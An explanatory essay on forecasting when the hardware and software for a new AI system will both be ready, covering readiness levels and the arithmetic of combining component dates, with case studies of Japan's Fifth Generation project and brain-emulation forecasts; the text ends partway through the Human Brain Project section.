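# Forecasting when the hardware and software for a new kind of AI system will be ready

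## How to estimate when hardware and software will both be ready

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or technique will exist, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. It became a discipline after the Second World War. In *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, the US National Academies trace its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Forecasting a new kind of AI system is more complicated because the system consists of programs and data running on a physical machine, and neither the programs nor the machine may exist yet. People still put dates on both. For example, a company announces a chip for a given year, a government funds a ten-year programme, or a researcher says that the hardware and software will be ready in ten years.

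A forecast that a system will be ready in ten years can mean several things. "Ready" might mean ready to demonstrate in a laboratory or ready to sell. "Ten years" might be the forecaster's best guess, the time by which they think there is an even chance of success, or the longest they think it could take. The forecast might cover the hardware, the software or both. This last ambiguity matters because ten years can be a sound estimate for the hardware and for the software separately, but too early to expect both.

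### What "ready" means

A system is ready when it can do a stated job outside a laboratory at a stated cost and reliability. This definition could apply at any of three stages, which are often years apart: a demonstration, where a prototype does the job under realistic conditions; a product that customers can buy; and wide use.

Engineers measure progress toward a product on a finer scale, the technology readiness levels. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* gives separate descriptions for hardware and software, which are shortened below.

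| Level | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific knowledge behind the concept | Basic properties and mathematics of the program |
| 2 | A practical use, still speculative | Basic principles in code, with synthetic data |
| 3 | Laboratory tests of the key predictions | Separate components with limited functions |
| 4 | A rough version that works in the laboratory | Key components that work together |
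| 5 | A better version that works in a simulated operating environment | The whole program running end to end in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A realistic prototype that works under critical conditions | A prototype that handles full-scale, realistic problems |
| 7 | An engineering unit that works in the actual operating environment | A prototype with all key functions and most bugs gone |
| 8 | The final product, through its tests | Debugged, documented and fully integrated software |
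| 9 | The final product in successful real use | The same, with continuing engineering support |

A demonstration, as defined above, corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7, and a product to levels 8 and 9. The scale does not measure wide use, since a spacecraft part can reach level 9 by flying one successful mission.

Suppose a forecaster says that a robot for sorting hospital laundry will be ready in ten years. In year 9, a prototype works for a week in one hospital. In year 15, a manufacturer sells a version that runs unattended at a price hospitals will pay, and by year 25 most hospitals have one. The forecast was a year too late for the demonstration, five years too early for the product and fifteen years too early for wide use. The forecaster and a critic can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the forecast succeeded, because it didn't define "ready".

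The distance between the stages is easy to underestimate. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, advises in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* that a technology should reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before product development starts. A prototype should therefore succeed before that work begins. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), which adapts the scale to programs that learn from data, says projects usually get stuck at level 5, where a research team hands its work to product engineers. Managers struggle to find resources for that step, and engineers call it "the valley of death". NASA gives the example of chevrons, the saw-toothed edges on some jet engine nozzles that reduce noise. They went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA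 manager called "almost meteoric", and a new computer with new software is much more complicated than a chevron.

Readiness also depends on how broad the system's job is. In 2022, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the readiness of AI technologies with their generality. It found high readiness for narrow tasks and much lower readiness for general versions of the same ability. A program that translates weather reports and one that translates any text therefore need separate forecasts. The Centre's assessment left out deployment costs, regulation and public acceptance, and GAO warns that a readiness assessment does not measure whether a project will meet its schedule. Turning a technology's current readiness level into a date requires further assumptions, starting with how the parts fit together.

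### How the dates of components combine

A component is anything the system needs before it works, such as a chip, a memory, an algorithm, a set of data or a body of programs. The joint date is the first date on which all the components are ready, so it is the date when the last one becomes ready. Lavin and colleagues apply the same rule to maturity, giving a system the lowest readiness level among its parts.

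A worked example shows how large this effect is. Suppose each component has a median waiting time of ten years, meaning an even chance of being ready by year 10. Suppose also that the waiting time is lognormal with a spread of 0.5, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each component then has about two chances in three of arriving between year 6 and year 16.5, and one chance in ten of taking longer than 19 years. The lognormal curve suits waiting times because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit.

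If two such components are independent, the chance that both are ready by year 10 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With three, it is 12.5%. The joint median is the year by which there is a 50% chance that all the components are ready. With two components, each must have a 71% chance of being ready by that year, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A 71% chance lies 0.545 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so the joint median is 10 × e^(0.5 × 0.545), or about year 13. The same calculation for three components gives about year 15.

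| Number of components or designs | All needed: chance by year 10 | All needed: median year | Any one will do: chance by year 10 | Any one will do: median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 13.1 | 75% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 15.1 | 87.5% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 3% | 17.6 | 97% | 5.7 |

The speaker with the ten-year remark may thus be right about each component but have only a one in four chance of being right about a system with two components, or one in eight with three. How many years the median slips depends on the spread and on how similar the components' dates are. With a spread of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the joint medians for two and three components are only about 11.5 and 12.3 years. At the original spread, a ten-year component paired with a five-year one has a joint median of about 10.5 years, because the five-year component is rarely the last to be ready.

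The most questionable assumption is that the components are independent. If they are fully correlated, so that whatever makes one early or late does the same to the others, they all arrive in the same year. The chance that all are ready by year 10 returns to 50%, and the joint median returns to ten years. Real projects fall between these two cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the waiting times, the chance by year 10 is one in three for two components and one in four for three, and the joint median for two is about 12 years. A shared budget or team raises the correlation. None of these figures includes time for integration, the work of making finished components run together, which GAO counts as a substantial part of product development. The system can't work before its slowest component is ready, and it usually takes a little longer.

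The arithmetic reverses when any one of several designs will do, because the joint date is then the date of the earliest design. Two independent designs with ten-year medians give a 75% chance that at least one is ready by year 10, and a joint median of 7.6 years. Developers use this deliberately, and GAO describes agencies that develop and test alternative technologies in parallel while it is unclear which will turn out better. A forecaster who follows only the best-known design will tend to predict dates that are too late. Correlation removes this advantage as well, since rival designs that depend on the same unproven factory process succeed or fail together. The two patterns can also be combined. If a system needs a new program and a chip of either of two designs, it has a 75% chance of its chip and a 50% chance of its program by year 10, so a 37.5% chance of both.

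Sometimes hardware and software are partial substitutes. Better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs, while better chips increase the computing a given budget buys. The system becomes feasible when the budget buys as much as the task needs. Suppose the task needs about 1,000 times more computing than anyone can afford today, a gap of about ten doublings. If affordable computing doubles every two years and algorithms don't improve, the gap closes in twenty years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every two years, it closes in ten. A forecaster who tracks only the chips would therefore predict a date ten years too late. The forecast can just as easily be too early, because the size of the initial gap is often a guess.

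### Why hardware and software hold each other back

The history of computing gives reasons to doubt the worked example's assumption that each component can be developed separately. Sara Hooker (2020) uses the phrase "the hardware lottery", in her paper *The Hardware Lottery*, for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Researchers had the essential methods decades before the networks worked well, but they lacked a machine that could do very many simple multiplications at once. The conventional processors of the time worked through their instructions largely in sequence.

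Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed to draw images for video games, filled the gap. In Hooker's example, researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores for an image-recognition task, and a year later another team matched the result with two such cores and four graphics chips. The algorithm already existed, but the hardware came later, from an industry that was making it for another purpose. A forecaster who looked only at AI projects in 1990 could hardly have predicted when that hardware would arrive.

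Delay of this kind can sustain itself. A chip manufacturer has little reason to design for an algorithm that nobody has shown to work, and researchers may be unable to show that it works without the chip. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and that hardware based on new materials takes ten to twenty years. Software can also prolong the delay. She argues that the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited AI based on logic and symbols, helped to keep researchers on that path. She compares the situation to the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that success requires every factor to be right. This is the all-needed case again. When an algorithm performs badly on today's machines, forecasters can't tell from the test results alone whether it is a poor idea or lacks one component.

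If programmers can start only when the machine exists, the time needed for the software is added to the time needed for the hardware. Ten years for the hardware and five for the software then make fifteen, whereas parallel work would finish both in about ten. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language technology, recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and write algorithms and tools for it before it is widely available, which saves time and also creates a market for the manufacturer. This is sensible when the machine's design is public and stable, but it helps less when the hardware is still a research project, because the specification may change.

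The hardware lottery continues with today's chips, which designers have tuned to the matrix multiplication that neural networks consist of, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that such chips could lock research into transformers, the type of network behind large language models, at the expense of approaches that lack efficient hardware, such as text diffusion. A new system that resembles the dominant kind can use existing machines and programs, while an unusual one must wait for its own, so a forecast of "ten years" deserves more doubt when the system is unusual.

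### Where a date comes from

Trend extrapolation uses a series of past measurements to estimate when a system will reach a threshold if improvement continues at the same rate. It assumes that the forces behind the improvement will persist and that crossing the threshold will produce the ability in question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chess. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extrapolated to a victory over the best human players in 1997, the year a computer did beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A new kind of AI system generally lacks the accepted rating scale and thirty years of data that were available for chess.

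Expert elicitation asks several specialists for dates or probabilities and combines their answers by a fixed procedure. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. The median usually becomes the group's forecast. The method assumes that specialists know something about timing as well as about their subject, and that their errors partly cancel, which they won't if everyone has learned the same optimistic story. Some critics also think the pull towards consensus suppresses useful dissent. Forecasters call a single specialist's intuitive answer a "genius forecast", which the National Academies consider particularly vulnerable to bias.

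A reference class is a set of similar past projects whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. The forecaster needs the planned and actual dates of those projects, including the abandoned ones, and assumes that the new project resembles them in whatever caused their delays. The method's weak point is the choice of projects. The National Academies describe a structured version in which at least five experts list analogies and rate how similar each one is, and a rule fixed beforehand then produces the forecast. This makes it harder to pick favorable cases after the fact.

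A roadmap is a developer's sequence of dated products or milestones. Developers base it on engineering plans, budgets and supplier commitments, often using information that no outsider has, and they assume that the money will last and that no step depends on a discovery. Planners often work backwards from the result they want, so the dates may reflect what would have to happen more than what probably will. Yet a roadmap can help bring about the events it lists. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve, and the US semiconductor industry later adopted his observation in its formal roadmap. *Quantitative Analysis of Technology Futures* (Ciarli, Coad and Rafols, 2015) makes the general point that studying the future also changes it.

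A component model makes the steps of the worked example explicit. It lists the parts, gives each a range of dates and specifies how they combine. For anything beyond a few parts, a computer draws random dates from the ranges thousands of times and counts the results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The model assumes that the list is complete and the correlations are about right. The estimated date will be too early if the list omits a component and too late if it omits an alternative. The ranges can come from any of the other methods. For example, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, took theirs from a reference class, using records of when past programmes had reached each readiness level.

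Ciarli and colleagues reviewed 22 quantitative techniques and recommend combining methods in a similar way. They conclude that none of the techniques is sufficient alone and that the forecasting techniques among them suit only quite short horizons. The National Academies call five years short-term and five to ten years medium-term, so a date ten years away is at the end of the medium term.

### What makes a forecast checkable

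To check a forecast, a reader needs a date, an event that anyone can measure, and a probability. Many published forecasts supply only the date. In *Evaluating Existing Persistent Forecasting Systems*, the National Academies quote a forecast from Delta Scan, a British government project of the 2000s, that radio-frequency tags for tracking objects "will probably be widely used" by government, industry, retailers and consumers by 2015. "Widely" has no threshold, and "probably" covers anything from 51% to near certainty. A reader could score the forecast as correct when thinking of warehouses, but as wrong when thinking of the accompanying promise that people would find mislaid objects by searching online.

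TechCast, an online forecasting service that William Halal launched at George Washington University in 1998, comes closer. It asks its experts when a technology will be adopted, how large the market will be and how confident they are, and encourages them to explain their answers. Confidence still needs to be defined, since "70% confident" might mean a 70% chance that the technology will be adopted by the stated year or a general feeling of understanding the subject.

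How much a missed forecast counts against the forecaster also depends on the stated probability. Events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence of a bad forecast. With many forecasts, we can test calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A date without a probability can't be tested this way, because its author can say afterwards that it was only a median or a target.

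The scored record of earlier forecasts is some of the best evidence about how far to rely on a new one. The National Academies' committee would object that accuracy is the wrong standard, since a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than having no forecast. That is a fair description of what forecasts are for, but a person deciding today cannot yet know how the decision will turn out.

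A checkable version of the ten-year remark might be "There is a 25% probability that, by the end of 2036, a customer will be able to buy, for under $50,000, a machine that does the stated job with fewer than one failure in 1,000 hours." A forecaster can add interim events, such as a prototype at level 6 by 2031, so that readers can learn sooner if the work has fallen behind.

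## Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–1992

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year programme to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, with hardware and software designed to fit each other. Earlier generations of computers had differed mainly in their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to increasingly dense integrated circuits. Fifth-generation computers were also meant to differ in what they did, drawing conclusions from stored knowledge and letting people talk to them in everyday language.

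A committee of the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) had worked on the idea since 1979. In its summary of the committee's findings, JIPDEC (1982) hoped that such systems would "appear in about ten years" and expected them to be in wide use in the 1990s. This forecast was unusual because the government could spend money to make it come true. MITI could pay engineers to build a machine of a given speed, but it had much less power over scientific discoveries or what customers bought, so the parts of the forecast that depended on these are the harder test.

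### What the engineers set out to build

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in most programming languages the programmer writes out the steps the computer must follow. Suppose a program contains two facts, that Hana is Ken's parent and that Ken is Yumi's parent. It also contains the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When someone asks for Yumi's grandparent, the computer matches the question to the rule, then finds that Ken is Yumi's parent, and then that Hana is Ken's. Each match of a question to a rule or fact is one logical inference, so this answer takes three. Engineers measured the speed of computers running logic programs in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

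The project began with Prolog, the best-known logic language. Rules in a logic program do not have to be in a fixed order, so the planners hoped hundreds of processors could work on one problem at once. Logic programming would then connect the parallel machine to the intelligent applications running on it.

The project aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), when a typical workstation ran at about 100,000. The engineers would spend three years on basic technologies, four on subsystems and three on the complete prototype. Koichi Furukawa, a project researcher, described this plan in an article reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. The work took place at a new research centre, the Institute for New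 Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and in Japanese computer companies. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

JIPDEC's list of applications included machine translation, question answering, and understanding speech and pictures. It wrote that the systems' intelligence would "approach that of a human being". Users would describe a program in ordinary language, and the computer would write it.

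The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book predicting that the project would have substantial success and warning that the United States would fall behind. John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language LISP, assessed the hardware and software separately in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had little doubt that the engineers would succeed in building parallel logic machines, which he considered a straightforward task. He doubted that ten years would be enough for the intelligent processing of knowledge, because some of it, such as common sense, needed fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule.

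### The results, goal by goal

| Goal | Result by 1993 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100 to 250 million, depending on the count | Met, near the lower end |
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | Five models, the largest with up to 512 | Partly met |
| A logic language linking machine and applications | KL1, which lacks Prolog's automatic search | Partly met |
| Applications of expert knowledge | Demonstrations, such as legal reasoning | Partly met |
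| Near-human understanding of language, speech and pictures | Research programs only | Missed |
| Wide use in the 1990s | Almost no use outside research | Missed |

Sources disagree about the speed of the project's final machine, the Parallel Inference Machine. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* gives about 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives 150 million. ICOT's *What is PIM?* gives about 250 million for a 512-processor model. That figure comes from "append", a very simple program that joins two lists, and ICOT seems to have multiplied the speed of one processor by 512. If so, the figure leaves out the time that processors spend waiting for one another. The meaning of LIPS had also changed. Tärnlund thought the project had more than reached its target, but he conceded that these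 "may not quite be the original LIPS". Nobody reported a speed close to the upper end of the target range. Furukawa, in the article that Kahaner reproduced, expected a machine in a large cabinet to reach 1 billion LIPS by about 2000.

ICOT's figures imply about half a million steps per second for each processor, roughly five times the speed of a workstation at the start of the project. The rest of the improvement came from using hundreds of processors together, which helped only programs that could be divided among them. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports parallel processing speeds from several dozen to hundreds of times that of one processor. It also mentions about 1,000 processors "in total", apparently across several machines, since the largest model had no more than 512 according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*.

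During the project, ICOT replaced Prolog with a new language, KL1, because Prolog had no built-in way to run several processes at once. When a rule leads to a dead end, Prolog goes back and tries the next one, so the programmer doesn't have to write the search through the alternatives. KL1 commits to a rule once the rule's conditions hold and never returns to the others. This made parallel programs practical, and Furukawa considered the design behind KL1 the most important achievement of the project. But it also removed much of what had made logic programming attractive for AI. The word "kernel" in the language's full name reflected a wish to restore Prolog's search eventually, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), but KL1 stayed basically the same until the project ended.

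ICOT described its programs for legal reasoning and for generating other programs as good enough to matter in practice. It also worked on circuit design, genetics, theorem proving and natural language. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found only demonstrations, none of them deployed. Feigenbaum had predicted ten years earlier that the project would succeed, which makes his later assessment more credible.

### What the outside evaluators concluded

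In June 1992, ICOT held a workshop where foreign scientists evaluated the project. It sought evaluators who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work, according to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, so the panel was hardly neutral. In his *Report*, Ehud Shapiro (1992) compared the event to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more time. Shapiro was himself a specialist in logic programming, and his language Concurrent Prolog had influenced the design of KL1.

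Their verdicts still varied widely. Tärnlund called the machines brilliant results, but said he was judging the project by its research plan rather than its larger vision. Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. He had also hoped that by 1992 the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well on their way, but neither had happened. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, had never believed that large parts of the plan were feasible, but he had expected to see some of the technology in use and was disappointed to find little.

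Wolfgang Bibel wrote in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that an economist would have to call the project a total failure, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". He rejected that standard for basic research and was "genuinely impressed" by the science, especially the use of one language to design both hardware and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought that making the plan had been the most valuable part of the project, and that the plan was as relevant in 1992 as in 1982. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests that much of the plan remained undone.

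The evaluators disagreed much less about the facts than about how to judge the project. Some considered it a success because of the prototype, while others looked for users and found almost none. Because the evaluators were friends whom ICOT had invited, their admissions about the lack of use deserve more weight than their praise.

### Why working machines found so few users

Special hardware has to stay ahead of ordinary computers, which improve every year because a far larger market pays for their development. The whole Fifth Generation project cost about ¥5 billion a year, less than 1% of the research spending of the electronics and communications equipment industry.

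A special machine with a fixed design loses its speed advantage as ordinary processors improve. Furukawa reported that the speed of one of ICOT's processors on sequential programs had quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improve at the same rate, doubling every 18 months, a special machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in five years, and one that starts out a hundred times faster loses it in ten. The lead starts shrinking when the engineers fix the design, so if the machine takes four years to build, its advantage falls by a factor of about six before anyone can use it. ICOT faced this problem. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, another of the 1992 evaluations, wrote that the last four years went mostly into building prototypes of technology that the researchers had envisioned in the middle stage. Throughout the project,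 commercial machines tended to overtake ICOT's workstations soon after they appeared.

A manufacturer can keep its lead by redesigning its machine as often as its competitors do, but it needs sales to pay for that. Japan's computer companies didn't expect those sales. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that they refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blame the companies' disenchantment on a language outside the mainstream and a lack of applications that customers found effective. Customers had little reason to buy a machine with few programs, which left programmers with few users to write for.

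Most of ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, which kept researchers elsewhere from trying it and sending back corrections, as Haridi and Sundström complained. ICOT sent some machines abroad, but the recipients made little use of them. In 1993 ICOT began a two-year follow-on project to move KL1 and its operating system to ordinary UNIX computers. By the end of 1994, a version of KL1 ran on standard workstations, and *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared it with the special machines.

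The choice of dedicated machines had seemed reasonable in 1982, when AI research worldwide was moving towards them. The project was also right that computing would move towards parallel processing, but it was more than ten years early. In the 2000s, when the speed of single processors stopped rising as it had before, manufacturers put several of them on each chip.

Faster inference also couldn't supply the knowledge that the applications needed. A logic program can only derive what its facts and rules already imply. With the three lines about Hana, Ken and Yumi, a program can answer questions about grandparents on any machine, but it can't answer a question about cousins, however fast the machine is. Translating an ordinary conversation takes a great deal of information about words, people and situations, and in a logic program somebody must first write that information down as facts and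 rules.

The organizers heard this warning at their conference in October 1981, before the project started. C. Read, who directed a research organisation owned by British banks, said that work on the contents of expert systems had to begin at once. Otherwise, he said in remarks that JIPDEC printed, they might have "the technical tools and no organised information to work on". When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". ICOT did later study knowledge representation and built a language-understanding program, but this work remained research. Translation and speech recognition eventually came into everyday use through programs that learn from large collections of examples. Those programs ended up running on graphics chips, as in the hardware lottery.

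In the component model's terms, the demonstration machine and its language were ready roughly on schedule, but the knowledge was not. According to Shapiro, the applications were also weak because the programmers had little time left once the hardware and software existed. He thought the people who needed the applications should have developed them where they would be used. Jacques-Louis Lions, a French mathematician on Read's panel in 1981, had already said that the planners had not consulted users enough.

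### The defence that the aim was research

Bibel defended the project by arguing that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. The technical documents provide good evidence for this. Furukawa reports that the formal goal was to develop a set of technologies and a prototype. *Research and development*, an ICOT paper from the middle of the project, also names a prototype of a highly parallel computer as the "ultimate target". By that standard, the project did most of what it had promised, about a year late. It also trained many computer scientists, which *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) counted among its less visible successes.

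The statements of 1982 weaken the defence that the project should be judged by its prototype. JIPDEC itself expected the computers to be widely used in the 1990s. It said they would help with farming, fishing, public services, energy use and the care of an ageing population, and a laboratory prototype could provide none of these benefits. The organizers used this forecast to justify public funding for the research. It is fair to judge the engineers by the prototype, but the forecast of wide use was wrong.

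Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, told the New York Times in June 1992 that critics had once considered the project too reckless. Now, he said, they were criticizing it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". Watkins reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

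## The promise to simulate a human brain within ten years

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was "not impossible" and that "we can do it in 10 years". Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, where researchers were simulating small pieces of rat brain on a supercomputer. If they succeeded, he said, they would send a hologram to TED to give a talk (Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, BBC News).

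A year earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) at Oxford University had published a different kind of forecast, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They listed what a simulated human brain would need and estimated when computers would be fast enough to run one. Sandberg later turned the list into a component model that gives a range of dates. Markram's date has passed without a simulated human brain, while the middle of Sandberg's range is still decades away.

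The Fifth Generation planners had specified a speed for their machine, but Markram gave no measure of success. By one reading, Eugene Izhikevich had already succeeded in 2005, when he ran a network of 100 billion simple neurons with 10^15 connections, the numbers that Sandberg and Bostrom use for a human brain. One second of activity took 50 days to compute, and the program generated the connections as it ran, so it didn't copy any actual brain. Markram probably wouldn't have accepted this as success. When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced in November 2009 that his team had simulated a cat brain, Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly set a strict standard. They wanted an emulation, meaning a model of a particular brain that behaves in essentially the same way as the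 original because the same processes occur inside it.

### What was measured and what was guessed

Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The most likely procedure starts with a preserved brain, which machines cut into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph the slices, and software traces the neurons and their connections through the stack. Researchers then add equations for how each part behaves and run the resulting model on a computer.

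| Component | Measured by 2009 | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Microscopes could resolve single connections in tiny samples | How much faster slicing and imaging would become |
| Turning scans into a model | Tracing cells by hand took 1–2 hours per cubic micrometre | When software would take over, and whether pictures reveal function |
| Knowledge of how neurons behave | Electrical behaviour of some neurons | How much detail a working model needs |
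| Computing power | Decades of data on speed and price | How long the trend would last, and how much power is enough |

Scanning methods already had the necessary resolution, but a whole brain was too large for them. The most promising slicing machine had cut samples no larger than 0.1 cubic millimetres, and a human brain is about 14 million times that size. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that 1,000 such machines, each running ten times faster than the existing one, could slice a brain in three and a half years. They calculated that 1,000 microscopes could photograph it in under four years if each had 1,000 electron beams and only a tenth of the brain needed the finest resolution. They thought such a microscope could be built within ten years.

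Tracing a whole brain by hand at the measured speed would take one person more than 100 billion years, so software would have to do the tracing. Even a perfect tracing might not be enough, because a picture of a connection doesn't necessarily show how strong it is or how it changes. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists had published its complete wiring in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of its neurons' electrical behavior.

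The required level of detail came from an informal poll of the workshop's participants. Most chose something between a model in which each neuron either fires or stays silent and one that also tracks the chemistry inside each neuron. This choice greatly affects the predicted date.

| Detail in the model | Arithmetic operations per second | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Top supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
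| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual firing neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemistry within neurons | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

Sandberg and Bostrom label both columns of dates with a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer column seems to start from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million. On their trend, a project with $1 million would have to wait about seven years past the dates in that column.

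Measurements give some support to the computing estimate once the level of detail is fixed. The largest simulation with electrical detail by 2006 had 11 billion connections, and a computer performing 11.5 trillion operations a second needed 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of its activity. Scaling this up to 10^15 connections in real time gives about 6 × 10^21 operations a second, close to the 10^22 in the table. The poll's range still runs from 2019 to 2087.

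Markram's ten years would end in 2019, which matches the most favourable date in that range. But his project modelled neurons in electrical detail, for which even the supercomputer trend gave a date of 2033. That estimate is for a simulation in real time, and a slower one would need less computing power. The estimate also covers only the computer, and a simulation would also need the scan and the knowledge to interpret it.

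Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if modeling the brain's electrical activity is enough, and that simple mammals could be emulated one or two decades earlier. They thought the most likely causes of delay were a lack of computing power and a lack of money for large scanning facilities.

### How the Monte Carlo model produces a date

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with ranges and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run represents one possible future and has six steps:

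1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models, and convert it into a required amount of computing power.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future price curve for computing, and find the year in which the budget buys enough power.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which large-scale research on scanning begins.
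5. Draw the time that scanning takes from then on, with an average of about 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Draw the time for the neuroscience from a wider range, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

For step 3, Sandberg used historical data on computing. He drew data points from the set at random, allowing repeats, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them, so each run had a slightly different trend that eventually levelled off. Three runs with invented dates show how the last step works:

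| Run | Computing | Scanning | Neuroscience | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2061 | 2032 | 2045 | 2061 |
| B | 2050 | 2043 | 2075 | 2075 |
| C | 2049 | 2055 | 2038 | 2055 |

The median arrival year here is 2061. Sandberg made 100,000 runs and got a median of 2064, with half the arrivals between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. Computing was the last component to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

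The median of 2064 covers only the runs in which emulation arrives. In 20% of the runs, computers never became powerful enough, and counting those runs would move the median to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg also assumed that scientists can work out how to interpret the scan. He gave no probability for this because he didn't think anyone could estimate it.

The result is also very sensitive to the price curve for computing. With an older set of computing data, the median for successful runs was 2059, but 51% of the runs never succeeded, so the model no longer predicted that emulation would probably happen. The blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon* criticised an early version of the model for assuming that the cost of computing would soon reach a floor. When Sandberg tried a simple exponential curve, which has no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed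 the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg wrote that alternative data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically, but they do change the predicted date substantially. The medians from the older data and the exponential curve are 56 years apart, while the middle half of his main forecast covers only 27 years.

The neuroscience input has even less support. Sandberg could cite the Human Genome Project as an engineering effort comparable to scanning, but he thought the right reference class for scan interpretation would "become apparent too late to be useful". He called the inputs in general "the author's own guesses" and advised treating the predictions with great skepticism.

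Sandberg's forecast is more useful than Markram's because a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and run the model again. Nobody can tell in 2026 whether it is more accurate, because its median date is 2064. Sandberg also made his forecast when half of Markram's ten years had passed.

### The Human Brain Project, 2013–2023

In 2013, the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large, long-term research programmes. Around the launch, he said that it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, the same time frame he had given in the TED talk four years earlier.

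The project's funders promised €1 billion. They eventually paid €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a history reprinted from Nature. About 500 scientists took part.

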